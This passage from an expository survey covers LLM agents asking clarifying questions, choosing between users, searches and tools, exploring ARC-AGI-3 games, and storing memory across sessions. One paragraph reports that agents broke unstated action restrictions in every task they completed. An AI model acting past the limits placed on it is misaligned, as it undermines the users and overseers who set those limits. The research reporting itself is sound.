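Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied three agents that search the literature and write long reports. They removed details that researchers often leave out of their first queries, and the agents were not told that a query might be incomplete. With the vaguest queries, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in 13 to 18 per cent of runs, depending on the benchmark, while DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch did so in at most 2 per cent. In most runs, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing.

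The reports from the vaguest queries covered 26 to 65 per cent less of what the original query called for, though their citations supported their claims about as well as before. One full query was about using tranexamic acid to treat bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the operation was left out, DR Tulu wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Checking the citations in such a report may not reveal that it answers a different question.

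In three of four conditions, reports that stated their assumptions lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents notice mainly the more serious gaps, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

Agents ask for missing information more often if they have a tool for asking, even if they aren't told to use it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models such a tool and ran each through 100 sessions of office work with incomplete instructions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43 per cent of the way through the run and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50 per cent of the way through, by which time they might already have done a lot of work based on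 a wrong guess.

How often an agent asks for clarification can depend more on the harness than on the model. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with something unclear or missing. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of the incomplete runs in one harness, NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent in the other three. The average rates for the five models differed less than those for the harnesses. A developer who wants to know whether a model asks on its own initiative therefore has to test it in more than one harness.

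Huang and colleagues also found that agents rarely ask when the limits on their actions are unclear. When the instructions didn't mention a restriction, agents completed 77.5 per cent of tasks but broke the restriction in every task they completed. Some of these cases may not be failures of monitoring, because an agent may have no reason to suspect a rule that nobody has mentioned. Users should state such rules at the start, since they can't count on the agent to ask.

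Deng and colleagues compared free and compulsory asking more directly. When they raised the limit from 5 to 20 turns, GPT-5 asked only 1.9 questions on average, up from 1.1. When they required it to ask eight questions before answering, its accuracy rose from 20 to 40 per cent. So GPT-5 could ask useful questions but usually didn't unless required to. The same requirement helped Claude Sonnet 4 only a little.

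Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make models ask for clarification more often. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort, and it asked for very few clarifications above the "low" level. They suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to improve its answer rather than to consider whether it has understood the question.

### Choosing between the user, a search and a tool

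The value-of-information rule also applies to searches and other tool calls, where the agent weighs the expected benefit against fees and waiting time. Because a search doesn't interrupt the user, an agent should usually look up public facts itself and ask the user only about things that no document contains. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that Claude Sonnet models do this when repairing software from vague reports, reading the code first and then asking about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions as Qwen 3 did from six. Qwen and DeepSeek asked immediately, including about details they could have found in the code, and DeepSeek's questions were often too technical for the user to answer.

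The opposite mistake is to search for something that only the user knows. In the InteractComp test, GPT-5 got 25.2 per cent right when it could only ask, but 13.7 per cent when it could both ask and search. Six of the other seven models for which Deng and colleagues report both figures also did better without search, though some only slightly. GPT-5 used fewer than half of its ten turns on average, so searching didn't simply leave it too few turns for questions. Perhaps agents treat search results as progress, even when the results can't reveal which of two things the user means.

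The agents that Wen and colleagues tested also tried to make up for vague queries by searching more widely. They moved between topics more often and found more new documents, but did not make more use of those documents in later searches. More of their search terms came from neither the query nor anything they had read. They were probably filling in the missing information with their own assumptions about what people usually want to know.

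Agents also call tools when they don't need them. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) distinguishes redundant calls, which fetch information the model can already supply, from irrelevant calls, which rely on an ability the tool doesn't have. A single web search for a well-known fact is a small waste, but an agent may make dozens of such decisions in a session.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) tested whether prompts can reduce unnecessary tool calls, either by discouraging them or by telling the model to reason first about whether it needs a tool. Some models failed completely when they had to reason about this in words, yet a probe of their activations still gave a strong signal of whether a call was necessary. A harness can use this signal even if the model doesn't. The researchers used a simple prediction from the activations to cut unnecessary calls without losing accuracy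 on hard tasks.

### Too many questions

An agent that asks about everything takes up users' time and may not produce better results. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that in software tasks, performance often levels off or falls as the number of questions grows, because some answers add irrelevant or unusable text to the agent's context. The researchers trained a model called CLARITI, rewarding it for questions that are relevant to the task and that a typical user can answer. It matched GPT-5's success rate of about 37 per cent while asking 3.0 questions on average, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

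Coding agents can miss necessary questions or ask needless ones. According to *CONTRA* (2026), agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions. Another method, ClarifyGPT, has the model write several programs for the same request and asks a question if they behave differently. This catches real ambiguities but also produces many needless questions, since programs can differ in ways the user doesn't care about. CONTRA checks which questions have answers that would change the program's behaviour, and stops asking when none remain. It struck the best balance between missed and needless questions with all four agents tested.

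An agent can also ask fewer questions without special training. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their value-of-information method on simulated cooking tasks in which users have unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied about 50 per cent of the preferences, roughly as many as an agent that always asked, with one-eleventh as many questions. When the model also saw examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56 to 59 per cent. A model trained specifically to ask questions in these tasks satisfied 44 per cent and needed roughly five times as many questions as the value-of-information method. As in Dong and colleagues' method, software around the model compares the value of asking with the value of acting, so the small number of questions is not evidence that the model would take a user's time into account by itself.

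Someone also has to set the software's penalty for asking a question. Researchers usually choose a figure or just count questions, but the right penalty depends on the user and how busy they are. With a penalty of 0.1, the finance agent should ask the accountant which kind of quarter they mean. If the accountant is rushing to close the books and the penalty is 0.4, the agent should instead use calendar quarters and state that assumption next to the total.

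## Exploring an unfamiliar environment without instructions

Sometimes nobody can answer an agent's question and no document contains the answer. Suppose the finance agent has to record refunds in an old accounting program whose manual has gone missing. One button reads "Post 2", and the agent can find out what it does only by pressing it. This is exploration, or seeking knowledge by acting. A careful agent does it in a loop:

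1. It forms a hypothesis, for example that "Post 2" sends an entry to the second ledger.
2. It chooses an action that would test the hypothesis, such as posting one cent to a test account.
3. It records the outcome, including any explanation that the outcome rules out.
4. It revises the hypothesis and picks the next test.

The second step takes the most care. The button might instead post an entry twice to the first ledger. An "Entry posted" message would fit both explanations, so the agent has to open both ledgers to find out which is right. It also has to track which of its beliefs are still guesses, since those are the ones worth testing.

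### When trying something new pays

An agent that explores spends time or money it could have spent on a method it already trusts. The standard model of this trade-off is the two-armed bandit, a pair of slot machines with different odds. Suppose a player knows machine A pays $1 on 60 per cent of turns. Machine B is new, and is equally likely to be a good machine that pays $1 on 90 per cent of turns or a bad one that pays $1 on 20 per cent. B pays 55 cents a turn on average, so a player with one turn left should exploit what they know and choose A.

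With ten turns left, playing only A earns $6.00 on average. The player could instead try B once, stay with it if it pays, and go back to A if it doesn't:

0.55 + 9 × (0.55 × 0.773 + 0.45 × 0.60) ≈ 6.80

The 0.773 is the chance that B pays again after paying once. It takes into account that a first payment makes B more likely to be the good machine. Trying B costs the player 5 cents on the first turn and gains about 85 cents over the other nine. But a player who alternates between the machines regardless of the results earns only $5.75, less than one who never explores. Too little exploration is harder to notice than too much, because a player who never tries B never sees evidence of a mistake.

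Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024) gave language models bandit problems of this kind and found that the models did not explore reliably. GPT-4 explored reliably only when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and outside software replaced the raw list of past turns with a summary of the results for each machine.

Later researchers mostly tried to train models to explore. According to *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2026), Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of exploration from many environments, and Gandhi and colleagues (2024) used records of searches. The paper argues that a model trained on such records learns to imitate exploration without practising it. But ordinary training by trial and error often produces an agent with one fixed way of acting that adapts poorly to a new task.

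### ARC-AGI-3, a test with no rules or stated goal

A bandit player knows what the levers do and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs reasoning tests and competitions, withheld both kinds of information in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no explanation of the keys, and the designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols that might reveal the goal.

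The prompt for models is almost as bare. It states that the model is playing a game and should win, and that its whole reply will carry over to the next turn. It doesn't suggest experimenting or forming hypotheses, so a model that does either shows the initiative that was rare in the tests of whether models ask for clarification.

Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. In one game, the player carries a symbol across a map to a matching object and has to transform the symbol on the way. A player who has worked out how to transform it can use that knowledge on the next level. The designers aimed for levels that random play would win less than once in 10,000 tries, so a player is unlikely to get through them by luck.

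The scoring rewards players who learn from few actions. If people typically need h actions for a level and the agent needs a, the agent's score for the level is

(h / a)²

up to a maximum of 115 per cent. An agent that needs 20 actions where people need 10 scores 25 per cent, and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the first has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, and an agent's score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completes.

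Very different performances can therefore get similar total scores. An agent that plays the first three of six levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 6/21, or 29 per cent. An agent that finishes all six but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 per cent, though it has understood the whole game. *DiG-bench* (2026) separates discovery from execution better by having models play the same text games with and without the rules.

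The action count includes both exploring a game and carrying out a plan. It doesn't include reasoning or running code, because they don't change the game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) gives an extreme example of inefficient exploration. The winner of an early competition, a small neural network called StochasticGoose, made nearly 350 fruitless clicks in one game before it learned which parts of the screen responded.

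When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, it means that some people solved each game. A typical person may well fail some of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. The figure for h is roughly the median among those who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

### Scores on the three sets of games

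ARC Prize divides the games into three sets. Anyone can study the 25 public games, which are deliberately easier. ARC Prize uses 55 semi-private games to test models through their developers' interfaces, and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition. The hidden games use largely different mechanics from the public ones, so a system's score on one set is weak evidence of its score on another.

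The official results for models come from the semi-private set:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Faisal doesn't say which set of games was used, but ARC Prize normally makes these comparisons on the semi-private games.

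ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two columns. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game with these settings, whereas no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to reconstruct its theory of the game from its notes, and may repeat tests it has already run.

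GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It wrote the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the state of play. With the Standard harness, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent and cut the cost from about $48,000 to about $26,000, because the model solved the games in fewer actions. In these games, at least, careful thought about the evidence can replace much trial and error.

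Competition entries face much tighter limits. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that ran a compressed open-weight model for nine hours on one graphics card, with no internet access. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard on Kaggle, which hosts the competition. This is not a score on the 25 public games. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won the competition with 72.56 per cent, and nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

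### How an agent writes and tests its own manual

Frieder's agents try a short batch of actions to test a hypothesis, then update their files. The files hold confirmed rules, ruled-out hypotheses and reusable scripts, and together they serve as a manual for the game. Recording the ruled-out hypotheses matters because the agent's context fills up during a long game, and without a record the agent could test the same wrong idea again. Frieder didn't train the model on the test games or give it a learned exploration strategy, and credits the result to many design choices, none of them decisive on its own.

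Several of the best systems on the public games write the game's rules as a program. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues divide this work into two problems. The agent must first decide what the coloured cells represent, for example that four blue cells form one block. It must then work out how each action changes those objects and write this as code.

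Suppose the program always moves the block one cell when the agent presses "right". The agent runs the program on the log of its earlier moves and finds that on turn 12 the block stayed where it was, next to a grey cell. It adds a rule that grey cells are walls and runs the whole log again. Once the program reproduces everything in the log, the agent can test long sequences of moves inside the program and play only the one that wins.

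*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) points out that the scoring encourages this approach, since a new experiment uses up an action and running a script on old moves doesn't. Retrodict, a system listed in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, requires a rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent may make another move. However, a program can match the whole log and still be wrong about anything the agent hasn't tried. If the block has never touched a yellow cell, checking against old moves won't reveal what yellow cells do. A good explorer therefore uses its actions to test what the log doesn't cover.

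*Memento 3* (2026) reports an agent that used this method to clear all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, only 44 per cent of the human baseline. A simpler system called baseline1, which also writes and checks a program, needed 8,347 actions.

A written manual can also preserve mistakes. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3*, an agent saw a bar and inferred that it had a limited number of moves. It filed this guess under "CONFIRMED MECHANICS" and relied on it from then on. The agent had lost track of the difference between what it had observed and what it had inferred, which is a failure of monitoring.

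Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system designed to prevent this. Each remembered rule has a mark from 1, for an untested guess, to 5, for a rule the agent has confirmed repeatedly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system scored 20.5 per cent on the public games, and Hermes, a rival harness, scored 8.3 per cent. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of the marks, and Karten accepts that misleading evidence can still give the system a wrong picture of a game.

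Continual Harness's higher score owes more to efficiency than to the number of levels it completed. It completed only 64 levels to Hermes's 70, but it averaged 1.48 times the human number of actions per level, while Hermes averaged 15.3 times. The score squares the ratio of human actions to the agent's, so a level at 1.48 times the human count earns 46 per cent and one at 15.3 times earns less than half a per cent. Most of Continual Harness's actions came from routines it had saved earlier, so it could explore a game's first levels and then play the later ones quickly. The set-up also explains part of the gap in actions, because Continual Harness had to stop once it reached five times the human count on a level, whereas Hermes could carry on and finish levels very slowly.

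### Why ARC Prize lists community harnesses separately

NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score on the public games from a model baseline of 30 per cent to 100 per cent, completing all 183 levels. AVO adds lasting memory, tools for writing and running code, and a supervisor that watches the agent and can step in when it stalls. Tycho also has 100 per cent on the community leaderboard, but neither result counts as an official score.

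ARC Prize gives two main reasons for this policy. First, a developer who has seen the public games can build solutions to them into a harness, even unintentionally. As an extreme example, ARC Prize released a harness that wins the public games by replaying human moves. Second, a developer can design a harness for this type of game in general, with strategies and tools that the model would otherwise have to devise itself. ARC Prize wants its official leaderboard to measure how a model copes with something nobody prepared it for, as the human players had to. A later section discusses the broader problem of what a score achieved with a harness shows about the model itself.

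ARC Prize's own tests support the first worry. It hired researchers to build harnesses with access to three public games, then ran those harnesses on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0 per cent both ways. The first result also suggests that reading the grid wasn't the model's difficulty, because it could play from the same frames once it had the right tools.

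The community scores are also self-reported, and not all developers calculate them the same way. Zeng and colleagues reached 98.98 per cent by running every game with Claude Opus 4.8, then using the stronger Claude Fable 5 to rerun games that scored below 80, and keeping the better result. This is a reasonable way to solve the games, but the resulting score isn't comparable with one from a single first attempt.

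NVIDIA first used AVO to write faster code for graphics chips, and says it changed only the task-specific tools and the evaluation for ARC-AGI-3. If so, the core of the system wasn't tailored to these games, which addresses the second worry. A run on the semi-private set would test this claim much better than the public games can. ARC Prize expects the most general harness ideas to end up inside the models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a prompting technique. At launch, ARC Prize's official policy was to report scores without any harness, but by September it was publishing the Provider Adapter results next to the standard ones.

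### Training a model to explore

Harnesses supply a structure for exploration, but developers can also train the model to explore. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* presents LaMer, a method based on reinforcement learning, which trains a model to repeat actions that led to a reward. Usually, the model makes many separate attempts at a task, and each attempt earns a reward only for its own success. An action that gathers information but doesn't help the current attempt earns nothing, so the model learns not to take it.

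LaMer links the attempts. The model gets up to three tries at the same task from the same starting point, and stops when it succeeds. After each failure it writes a reflection on what went wrong and what to do next, and the record of earlier tries stays in its context. The reward for an action in attempt n is then

Gₙ = gₙ + Σₘ γᵐ⁻ⁿ gₘ

where gₙ is what the model earns in the rest of that attempt, gₘ is what it earns in each later attempt m, and γ sets how much later success counts. The default is 0.6.

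Suppose a model has two attempts at a puzzle. It can guess each time, with a 20 per cent chance of success, or use the first attempt to learn how the puzzle works and then have an 80 per cent chance of success on the second. If only the current attempt counts, the expected reward is 0 for exploring and 0.2 for guessing. LaMer's reward also counts success on the second attempt, weighted by 0.6. Exploring then has an expected reward of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Guessing has 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.2 ≈ 0.30, where 0.8 is the chance that the first guess fails and a second is needed, so training favours exploration.

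The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with LaMer and with several ordinary methods, using the same number of attempts for each update. These are the success rates for LaMer and the strongest ordinary method:

| Task | Ordinary, first try | Ordinary, within three | LaMer, first try | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
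| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop, a simulated online shop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, which hide information from the player, the LaMer model did worse on its first try and much better by its third, as expected of a model that gives up some early success to learn more. Sokoban hides nothing, so the improvement there probably comes more from learning from failed plans than from uncovering facts. Reflection alone can't explain the results, because an untrained model that reflected between tries at Minesweeper improved only from 5.5 to 9.8 per cent.

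The paper also reports that LaMer models do better than models trained in the ordinary way on harder versions of these tasks and on kinds of task they had not seen in training. These results matter more than the scores in the table, because a model could do well on familiar tasks by memorising where to look.

The right value of γ depends on whether the agent will get another try. A high value encourages it to use early attempts as experiments, which suits a puzzle it can restart. The finance agent can experiment with a one-cent entry in a test account, but it should not experiment with a real payment to a supplier.

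## How experience is carried from one session to the next

To use what it learned about the "Post 2" button next week, the finance agent or its harness has to store that knowledge and bring it back at the right moment. Most systems that do this follow the same steps. Suppose a table of refunds holds amounts in cents, and nothing in the table mentions this:

1. The agent acts. It adds up the amount column and reports refunds of $4,812,500.
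2. It receives feedback. The accountant replies that the total should be $48,125.
3. It extracts a lesson. The reported total is exactly 100 times too high, so the column probably holds cents.
4. It stores the lesson in a file, with the name of the table.
5. It retrieves the lesson. When another request about refunds arrives in a new session, the agent or the harness puts the note into the context.
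6. It applies the lesson by dividing the new total by 100.
7. It revises the lesson. In spring the company converts the table to dollars, a total comes out 100 times too low, and the agent corrects the note.

Extracting the right lesson is hard because one correction supports several. "Last quarter's refunds were $48,125" is true, but it helps only if somebody asks the same question again. "Divide all amounts by 100" would make every total wrong for a table that stores amounts in dollars. The useful lesson is that this particular table stores amounts in cents, which the agent can easily test by comparing one row with an invoice.

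Retrieval can fail even if the stored lesson is perfect. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but selected only six entries from its memory before it saw each task. The right rule was in memory 154 times when a puzzle came back, but the agent received it only 40 of those times.

Researchers have studied revision the least. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers that found more work on accumulating and retrieving information than on correcting or discarding it.

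### What different designs keep

Written lessons of this kind go back to Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the record of what the agent did, writes a short explanation of what went wrong, and adds it to the prompt for the next attempt at the same task. In *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026) point out that the agent doesn't carry these lessons over to the next task, even if they would help there, and that many tasks allow no second attempt, as when a cook has already used up the ingredients.

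Voyager, the Minecraft agent from the same year, carries over programs instead. When a program achieves its goal, such as making a stone pickaxe, Voyager saves the code in a library with a written description. For a new task, it looks up the saved programs whose descriptions best match the task and can call them from new programs. The finance agent could likewise save a function that totals refunds and divides by 100. A function is harder to misapply than a note because the division happens every time the agent calls it. However, it helps only with requests that fit it.

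Several later designs store experience as text. The simplest puts the full history of earlier sessions into the context. This loses nothing until the context is full, but the model has to find the accountant's correction among thousands of lines and draw the lesson again each time.

A notepad is a set of files that the model itself writes, as with Anthropic's memory tool. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a similar service, in which a memory folder holds up to 2,000 files of at most 100 kB each. Anthropic recommends many small files over a few large ones.

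Mem0 makes notes automatically instead of leaving the agent to decide when to make them. After an exchange, a language model picks out facts worth keeping and compares each with the most similar entries already in the store. It then adds, changes or deletes an entry, or does nothing. When a new request comes in, the harness searches for entries with a similar meaning and adds them to the context.

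ACE (Agentic Context Engineering) maintains a playbook of short entries. A model attempts a task, a second model call looks for lessons in the attempt, and a third merges them into the playbook as small edits. The edits are small because a model that repeatedly rewrites a whole document tends to shorten it and lose details. As the playbook grows, it can use many tokens, because ACE puts all of it into every prompt. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) report in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control* that their method used 5.7 to 62.5 times fewer tokens per task than ACE did with GPT-5.2.

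| Design | What it keeps | Who chooses what to keep | Who chooses what the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every message and action | Nobody, since it keeps everything | The harness |
| Notepad | Files in the model's own words | The model | The model |
| Mem0 | Short facts | A language model, whenever the harness calls it | The harness, by similarity |
| ACE | A playbook of short entries | Language models in fixed roles | Nobody, since all of it goes into the prompt |
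| Voyager | Programs that worked | The harness, after a check for success | The harness, by similarity |
| Weight updates | Changed parameters | The training procedure | There is nothing to read |

Unlike these designs, the one by Zhao and colleagues decides for each task whether the agent needs its past experience. A small program outside the model chooses whether to supply nothing, past cases, general guidance, or new guidance that a model distils from the cases. It bases the choice on how relevant, reliable and varied the retrieved entries are, and it learns from the outcome of every task. No fixed choice was consistently best in their experiments, which supports making the decision separately for each task.

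### Anthropic's memory experiments

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) examines the notepad and several additions to it. Anthropic counts as memory only what an agent learns from experience and can read in a later session. This excludes changes to the weights, learning within one conversation, and the summaries that let an agent continue after its context fills up. 박정환 (2026), in *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)*, sets out the four layers that the study distinguishes. Applied to the refunds table, they would look like this:

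| Layer | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Full transcripts of past sessions | The accountant's correction, word for word |
| Curated notes | Observations, rules and plans the agent thought important | "Refund amounts are in cents, confirmed against an invoice" |
| Linked wiki | Pages by topic, with links between them | A page on the refunds table, linked to one on currencies |
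| Injected summary | A short text that the harness loads into every session | "Check units before adding up amounts; see the refunds page" |

One of the experiments closely resembles the finance agent's work. Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database, learns the correct answer after each one, and may then write a note. Every question starts a new session, so only the notes carry over. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account from a Chinese technology outlet, compares how the models used their notes. Sonnet 4.6 wrote guesses about its mistakes in scattered files and didn't test them. Opus 4.7 collected its notes in one document and began marking which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to complete the loop, and most of its entries gave a rule and the evidence for it.

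According to 박정환, memory raised Opus 5's average score from 0.564 to about 0.82, and Opus 5.5's from 0.655 to 0.838. Opus 5.5 gained less only because it started from a higher score. These agents always found out the right answer, but the finance agent may not. If an accountant fixes a wrong total without telling the agent, it can't learn from the mistake.

机器之心 reports that Anthropic also varied the instructions. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, and adding a sentence that told it to read them and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes first about nine times out of ten without being told to. This is some evidence of INITIATIVE, though of a weak form, because the harness automatically adds a description of the memory folder to the system prompt. More detailed rules could do harm. When told to record only failures, Opus 4.7 and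 Opus 5 lost most of the benefit of having a memory, perhaps because their notes left out the queries that worked.

### What two models wrote down while playing Pokémon

In another experiment, models played the video game Pokémon Red with a folder for notes. 机器之心 and InternetUA's *Аналіз минулого досвіду. Anthropic навчила Claude бачити сни та виправляти власні помилки* (2026) give these figures for the state of play after about 10,000 steps:

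| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Length of all notes | About 978,000 characters | About 43,400 characters |
| Badges won, which mark progress | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. These files kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort on them. Around step 10,000, it began a fourth "master" folder. Over the next 17 steps, it created six files, deleted nine and did nothing in the game. Fable 5 recorded goals, plans, routes and rules, which would otherwise be lost when the session ended, and left out whatever the screen shows on every turn, such as its money and position.

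This doesn't show that writing fewer notes caused the progress, because Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would probably have played better with any notes, or with none. A fair test would give the same model each kind of folder. Some of Fable 5's notes were also poorly supported. After seven failed attempts to catch one creature, it changed the timing of its button presses, succeeded on the next throw, and wrote a rule that it should change the timing after three failures. The game decides catches partly by chance, so one success is weak evidence for the rule.

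### Dreaming and the linked wiki

An agent writes notes before it knows what will matter later, and it may misunderstand what is happening when it writes them. Anthropic therefore tested "dreaming", in which a model compares the agent's notes with transcripts of past sessions while the agent is idle, then corrects or reorganises the notes. Researchers at Letta, which builds agents with memory, and the University of California, Berkeley, had earlier proposed this use of idle time, which they called "sleep-time compute".

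机器之心 describes how Claude corrected a mistaken note about Pokémon Red. Claude was using a building as a landmark to get past a mountain, but its note put the building on the east side when it was on the west. It concluded that it had already crossed the mountain, and then fell down a one-way slope back to its earlier route. Anthropic ran dreaming on the folder that contained the note, and Claude found the contradiction in the transcript and rewrote the note. With the new note it crossed the mountain and reached the next city, whereas with the old one it fell back three times and never got there.

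That is a single pair of runs, so it shows that dreaming can repair a note but not how often it does. The repair worked because the transcript contained the evidence. If the accountant never mentions the wrong total, rereading the transcript will not reveal that the column is in cents.

Dreaming can also build a wiki out of scattered material. The Agentic AI Foundation credits Andrej Karpathy with a similar design, in which a model keeps a set of linked text files up to date as it reads new sources. For its largest test, Anthropic used about 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, Opus 5 agents explored the files, wrote pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the originals. Anthropic then graded answers to 25 questions about the files:

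| What Claude could use | Grading criteria met |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search alone | 53% |
| Wiki and search | 61% |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki alone was slightly worse than plain search, so it helped by guiding the search. Using both together also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. But if each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, it would take 6,400 questions to save as many tokens as it took to build the wiki. The test also has little to do with learning from experience as Anthropic defines it, because the files came from a company's archive, not from the agent's own past work.

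In tests with legal documents, the benefit of a wiki depended on whether the answers were spread across several files. On 24 questions about company takeovers, more than half of which required information from several files, Claude scored 87 per cent with a wiki and 73 per cent with search alone. The wiki brought no clear gain when a search of single files could find most of what the grading required. In another task, Claude was supposed to condense ten documents totalling 115 kB into a wiki, but produced 68 pages totalling 203 kB.

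When several agents built a wiki together, they overwrote each other's entries in a shared table of contract terms, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic had Claude examine the failure and rewrite its own instructions for building the wiki. Under the new instructions, a single agent wrote each contract's page and quoted the terms exactly, and coverage rose. This is a small case of an agent learning how to learn, in Liu and van der Schaar's sense, although Anthropic set up the process. Coverage rose on the same task that had exposed the failure, so the new instructions may not suit other documents.

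The injected summary avoids the retrieval problem in Lorica's example, because the harness loads it every time. But it has to stay short because it uses up context in every session, and one wrong line affects all of them. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kB of its main memory file, which serves as an index to its other memory files.

### Training a model to write better lessons

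Anthropic's newer models write better notes than its older ones, but its study doesn't isolate the cause. Shalev and colleagues trained the skill directly, using two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One copy, the "actor", attempts a batch of three or five tasks under a system prompt. The other, the "reflector", then reads the complete record of those attempts and writes a new system prompt for the actor. The actor never sees the same task twice, so the new prompt has to contain something that works on similar tasks.

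To train the reflector, Shalev and colleagues had it write several candidate prompts, replayed the old batch with each, and rewarded the candidates according to how well the actor did. This reward could favour a prompt that states where the potato is in one kitchen. To discourage that, they instructed the reflector to write for future tasks. The tests used types of task that were absent from training. In one, the actor had to cool objects in a simulated house, and the reflector wrote a new prompt directing it to look for a fridge, although no training task had involved cooling.

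These are the success rates with batches of five. The first two rows come from ALFWorld, the simulated house, and the others from MiniHack, a set of small grid games:

| Task type | Initial prompt | Untrained reflector | Trained reflector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool and place an object | 13.3% | 38.8% | 48.0% |
| Place two objects | 27.7% | 28.3% | 41.2% |
| Cross a dark room | 35.0% | 42.8% | 48.1% |
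| Read an item | 29.1% | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| Put on an item | 24.8% | 22.8% | 34.1% |
| Use a wand | 10.4% | 23.1% | 27.8% |

Each result uses the best of ten successive prompts, which the researchers chose by their scores on the same tasks they report. This inflates both reflectors' scores relative to the initial prompt, but the comparison between the reflectors is fair. With batches of three, the trained reflector again did better on every type except the wand, where it scored 14.1 per cent and the untrained one scored 18.8 per cent.

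Shalev and colleagues also conclude that the prompts keep improving after the fourth turn, where the training data stopped, but the evidence is weak. Their graph shows the best result so far, which can't go down. They report that between 32.5 and 55 per cent of the best prompts appeared after turn four, but about 60 per cent would appear there by chance if all ten prompts were equally good on average.

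Training transferred to a different environment with mixed results. With batches of five, a reflector trained only on MiniHack beat the untrained one on four of six types of ALFWorld task, scoring 40.6 per cent against 21.9 per cent on heating objects, for example. It did worse on the other two by four or five points. With batches of three, it did worse on all six. Shalev and colleagues suggest that small batches contain too few successes to learn from. On this evidence, training taught the model something general about learning from records, but the benefit was unreliable.

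### RetroAgent

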